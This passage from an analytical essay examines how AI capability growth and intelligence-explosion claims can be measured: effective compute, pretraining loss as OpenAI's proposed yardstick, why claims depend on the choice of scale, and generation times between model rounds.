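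Υ and the reciprocal of its gap aren't similar in this sense, since only the reciprocal can become infinite. Both still show whether a system reaches AIXI's score by a given date. In the example with the halving gap, no system ever does, so any scale that gives a finite value to every score below AIXI's will show finite growth at every date, however steep the curve looks.

#### Why efficiency replaces intelligence

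Most recent models of an intelligence explosion start from an equation of the form

dA/dt = k × Aʳ

where A is the capability of AI, t is time, and k and r are constants. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is greater than 1, growth is hyperbolic and A becomes infinite on a definite date. The difficulty is that nobody has an agreed unit for A. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that researchers often choose computational efficiency, as Tom Davidson and colleagues do in a recent model. In that model, AI systems do research as well as people, and A measures how much of this work a given amount of computing power can do.

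The amount of research labour is then the computing power C times A. Twice as much labour may bring less than twice the progress, because researchers duplicate one another's work, so the model raises labour to a power λ of at most 1. Another number, β, describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Together these give

dA/dt = δ × Cλ × A^(1 + λ − β)

where Cλ stands for C raised to the power λ, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. If computing power stays the same, growth is hyperbolic when λ is greater than β. Efficiency has a true zero and a meaningful ratio, and the result doesn't depend on small changes to the scale. If we measured the square of efficiency, for example, an exponent of 1.5 would become 1.25, which is still above 1.

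*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore calls the outcome an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. It describes the model as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also make their successors more intelligent, but states that the intelligence explosion itself remains unmodelled. Even unlimited computing power might not give current kinds of systems every intellectual skill. For example, a system that learns from automatically checked answers may stop improving at tasks where no simple program can check the quality of the work.

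### Growth in effective compute

The 2026 Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, whose authors include Legg and Hutter, also keeps Υ separate from its growth figures. The report uses universal intelligence to formally ground the idea of a continuum from human-level AI to AIXI, not as a literal measurement of actual systems. For rates of progress, Genewein and colleagues use "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms.

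Annual growth in effective compute can be estimated by multiplying three factors. Computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms about threefold. The product is 11.25, rounded down to 10 as a conservative estimate, though each factor is uncertain. If this growth continued for ten years, effective compute would increase by a factor of ten billion.

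Genewein and colleagues then ask how effective compute translates into ability. If each equal gain in ability takes ten times as much effective compute, tenfold annual growth in compute gives steady progress. If ability is proportional to effective compute, it grows exponentially too. They consider either outcome possible, or anything in between, and add that self-improvement could in principle make growth hyperbolic. As in the transistor example, the rate of growth depends on the scale chosen. They report some evidence of faster than linear growth on many benchmarks, but each benchmark has its own scale and usually a maximum score.

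Effective compute is also harder to measure than the multiplication suggests. A new algorithm is three times as efficient as an old one if it reaches the same performance with a third of the computing power. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which an improved design saves a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10²⁰ operations and a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. The same algorithm's measured contribution to growth therefore depends on the size of the run. Davidson thinks companies probably measure their progress every few months, at scales close enough together to keep this effect small, and asks them to publish the data.

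In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han combined publicly known training methods and collections of text from different years between 2019 and 2025. With a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Multiplying the two gives a gain of about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, compared with threefold a year in the DeepMind report. The two figures are compatible because Patel and Han used much smaller training runs than leading companies do and tested the models on ten relatively easy benchmarks. But over ten years, threefold annual growth would produce a gain almost 100 times as large as 1.9-fold growth would.

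### A growth claim measured on one body of text

In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of growth measured in units of information. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), its chief scientist, Pachocki, argues that most of the intelligence of modern AI comes from training a model to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data. He proposed that companies use the ability to predict as a shared measure and agree on limits they would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models better.

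The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. For every token in a text, we take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it given the preceding tokens, then average the results. The average is in nats per token, and a lower number means better prediction. C-test ONE measures its descriptions in the same way, but it uses bits and adds them up instead of averaging.

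OpenAI measured its models' loss on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 nats per token for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a later model that produced groundbreaking results in mathematics. At these rates, encoding a million tokens of this code would take about 1.43 million bits with GPT-3.5 and 1.10 million with the later model.

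METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. For a million tokens of code, the annual reduction rose from about 32,000 bits to 225,000.

This claim is unusually precise about the quantity, the text and the date of the change. One objection to claims of acceleration is that a different scale could straighten the curve, but a smooth change of scale can't remove a sudden bend. Both lines have the same loss at the bend, so the new scale multiplies their slopes by the same factor. The ratio of the slopes there stays 7.1 whether we plot the loss, its square or its logarithm. To remove the bend, a scale would need a sudden bend of its own at exactly the loss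 OpenAI had reached in February 2026.

But the ratio depends on having measured the bend correctly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that OpenAI admits its sample of code is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but raises a related concern that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the figures may not correct for the change. If two models each have a total loss of 1,000 nats on the same text, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900, their losses per token are 1 and 1.11, although they predict the text equally well. A change to longer tokens could therefore hide some of the earlier progress and make the later acceleration look larger. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead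 would avoid this.

Even if the bend is real, its cause may be ordinary. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Solving those problems, applying two years of accumulated research and using computing power already available could produce a sudden improvement. On this reading, the record shows one company catching up, and its new rate may not last. The rate can't last five years in any case, because loss can't be negative and a fall of 0.156 a year from 0.76 would reach zero before then.

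The real limit is probably higher than zero, because no model can predict every detail of new code. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki himself lists not knowing this limit among the difficulties. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have closed a quarter of the gap if the limit were 0.3, and almost half if it were 0.6. We know which agent defines the maximum of Υ, though not its score, whereas the ideal predictor of code would depend on who writes the code and what the model already knows about them.

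#### From better prediction to greater ability

Larsen and colleagues also imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would give any text containing that letter a probability of zero, so its loss on that text would be infinite. They use the example to show how a company could cheat on a limit, but it also shows that loss and ability differ by definition. Any link between them is an empirical finding about models trained in similar ways. Patel and Han avoided comparing their models by loss on a fixed text because each model had learned from different data and would predict some texts better than others.

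The link between loss and capability is also incomplete. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and pointed out that loss leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz observes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Judged by loss alone, OpenAI made very little progress in a period when it developed models that reason before they answer.

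Ability can grow while loss stays the same, and a faster fall in loss need not mean proportionally faster growth in ability. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. The record supports the claim that OpenAI's models are getting better at predicting the company's code, and that this improvement is speeding up. Extending this claim to intelligence would require a justified rule for converting nats of loss into ability.

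### Claims that hold for several measures

A defender of growth claims can fix a reference machine or baseline in advance, so that nobody can choose it to suit the result. The defender can also name a whole class of machines, baselines or texts and claim only what holds for every member. One such claim would be that the annual gain in Υ increased for three years in a row on each of five reference machines published before anyone built the systems. Hibbard's rigged machines wouldn't refute that claim, because they aren't among the five. A critic would have to show that the class was a bad choice or that the result failed for one of its members.

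*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* is a small example of this approach. In it, Ivanov studied reasoning models that anyone can download. He estimates that, among models with the same loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise 52 percent as fast as they do for the best such models overall (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 75 percent). The estimate changes little whether he calculates loss on code, web pages or a mixture of texts, so it depends less on the choice of text than OpenAI's record does. It still depends on the capability index he uses.

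A claim can also fail such a test. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in AI capabilities on four measures and found it on three. On the fourth, an index based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, a single straight line fitted best. That benchmark gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't trained their models for these conditions, which would explain the lack of acceleration there. The defender can then say that capabilities accelerated on three of the four measures, but not that general intelligence accelerated.

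#### What wider classes allow

As the class of reference machines widens, fewer claims hold for all of them. If the class includes every universal machine, almost no ranking of agents holds across it, and claims about growth fail as well. If the interpreters between two machines are 100 bits long, the ratio bound allows the growth of Υ over any period to differ between them by up to 200 doublings. Υ may not be able to double even ten times before reaching its maximum, so the bound is too loose to usefully limit its rate of growth.

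Measures in bits can do better because they can keep rising. Suppose the scores for the same result under two baselines never differ by more than 100 bits. The gains measured over any period can then differ by at most 200 bits. Over ten years that is 20 bits a year, which could hide almost any trend, but over a thousand years it is only 0.2 bits a year, so the two baselines would nearly agree on the average rate of growth. This works only for a series of tasks without a maximum score, and it takes too long to help anyone who wants to know about the next few years.

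One could widen the class of scales rather than the class of machines, and check which claims about growth remain true. A claim that one system is better than another remains true under every change of scale that preserves order. A sudden bend in a growth curve remains under every smooth change of scale, and infinite growth by a certain date remains under any change between similar measures. A gradual acceleration can disappear under any of these kinds of change, but most forecasts of an intelligence explosion predict gradual acceleration in the years before anything becomes infinite.

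#### Measuring time instead of intelligence

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests measuring time, which already has an uncontroversial scale. Self-improvement happens in rounds, as one system helps to build the next, and the paper calls the length of each round the generation time. If every round takes at least some fixed minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite amount, so capability can't become infinite by any date, however large those amounts are. For capability to become infinite within a finite period, generation times must shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into it, as they do in Solomonoff's model.

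A time measured in months does not depend on the choice of reference machine, and companies could record how long each round takes, from designing and training a model to putting it to work on the next one. The paper suggests that governments might require leading companies to report these times. If a round could never take less than a month, the rounds in Solomonoff's model would last 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and then one month each. Computer speed would then double every month, which is extremely fast but ordinary exponential growth.

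Generation times alone can't show how much each round improves a system, since a company could shorten its rounds by making smaller changes. Infinite growth also requires the improvements to add up to more than any fixed limit, and checking that requires a measure of capability. The paper also warns that no finite record can confirm that an explosion is under way. A capability that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after that is growing faster than exponentially, but if the monthly rate keeps rising by ten points each month, the capability will still be finite on any given date.
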